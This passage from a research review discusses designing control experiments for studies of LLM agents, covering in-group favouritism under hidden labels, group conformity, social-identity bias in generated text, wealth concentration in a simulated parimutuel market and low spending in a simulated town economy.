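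Chen's one-time test is unsuitable for training such a learner. With no future rounds, the learner gains nothing by giving points away, so it would keep all ten and show no favouritism. Training should use a repeated game in which partners can return favours and each point is worth more to the recipient than to the giver. Otherwise, a language model's generosity could be mistaken for a difference in favouritism.

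Hiding labels alone does not remove a group's influence once agents share a history. Many of Chen's agents continued to favour their own group because they remembered its members by name. When the candidates also received new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Lee's agents showed no bias with hidden labels because they had never seen who belonged to which group. A matched design should therefore hide labels in two conditions, one with familiar partners and one with new names.

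Labels also affect whose opinions a model follows. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models are less likely to follow a majority from another group, even when the groups are only labelled Blue and Green. Conformity to the model's own group increased most when its members were fellow AIs. From-scratch agents could take the test with colours, but the fellow-AI condition has no text-free equivalent, because "AI" and "human" mean nothing to these agents beyond what they experience in the task.

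Changing the training data gives more direct evidence that human text influences what language models write about groups. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* tested 77 models by having them complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the in-group and disparaged outsiders, and carefully curating the training data substantially reduced these biases.

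However, a model's behaviour may not match what it writes. After Chen moved agents to a new group, three of the models usually wrote that they still belonged to the old group but gave their points to members of the new one. Training a model on curated text and then giving it the costly allocation task would show whether the training text affects behaviour too.

### Markets with one winner

Qian created a parimutuel market in which three agents bet on the state of a small simulated world. All bets went into one pool, and the agents who bet on the correct outcome shared it in proportion to their stakes. Each agent saw the same piece of information through its own sensor. One sensor was always right, one was wrong 10% of the time, and one was wrong 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the agent with the perfect sensor held at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs.

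This result requires neither human text nor learning. Suppose each agent follows a fixed rule and spreads its wealth over the outcomes according to their probabilities. When the 10% sensor is right, its owner has put 90% of its wealth on the outcomes that the perfect sensor indicates, so the best-informed agent gains on it by a factor of 1/0.9. When the sensor is wrong, the factor is 10. With four errors in 40 rounds, the ratio of their wealth grows by

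(1/0.9)³⁶ × 10⁴ ≈ 444,000

The agents in Qian's market often bet everything on what their sensor showed, which is even riskier. A single error can leave such an agent with nothing, and a sensor with a 10% error rate has only a 1.5% chance of making no errors in 40 rounds.

Identical information did not guarantee equal wealth. In another market, two agents received the same signals, and Qian predicted that they would finish with nearly equal wealth in at least four of five runs. They did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. If one of the pair placed a stray bet on the wrong outcome, it could lose everything through bad luck and never recover, as in the yard-sale model.

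A control for this market needs both agents that bet by a fixed rule and agents that learn. Rewarding a learner for expected wealth in each round encourages all-in bets, while rewarding it for the logarithm of wealth encourages it to spread its stakes. If the language models bet everything because of something in their training, a learner rewarded for the logarithm of wealth would be the wrong comparison on its own.

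In Regmi and colleagues' simulated town, wealth stayed concentrated mostly because little money passed between agents. After two weeks, the agents ranked by wealth in almost the same order as at the start. When 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, they still held 96.7% of the money 311 simulated hours later. They spent 3–4% of the windfall, whereas human households typically spend 20–50%. The agents' low spending is therefore not a simple copy of human habits, though something else in their training may have caused it.

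Replacing the language model with another changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured. The p-value of 0.0039 is 2/2⁹, the smallest possible with nine matched pairs of runs, so each outcome changed in the same direction in all nine pairs. Both models had learned from human text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human text. Removing the agents' memory made no detectable difference, so a from-scratch learner without memory might be an adequate control for this economy, although it could not be one for Chen's allocation game.
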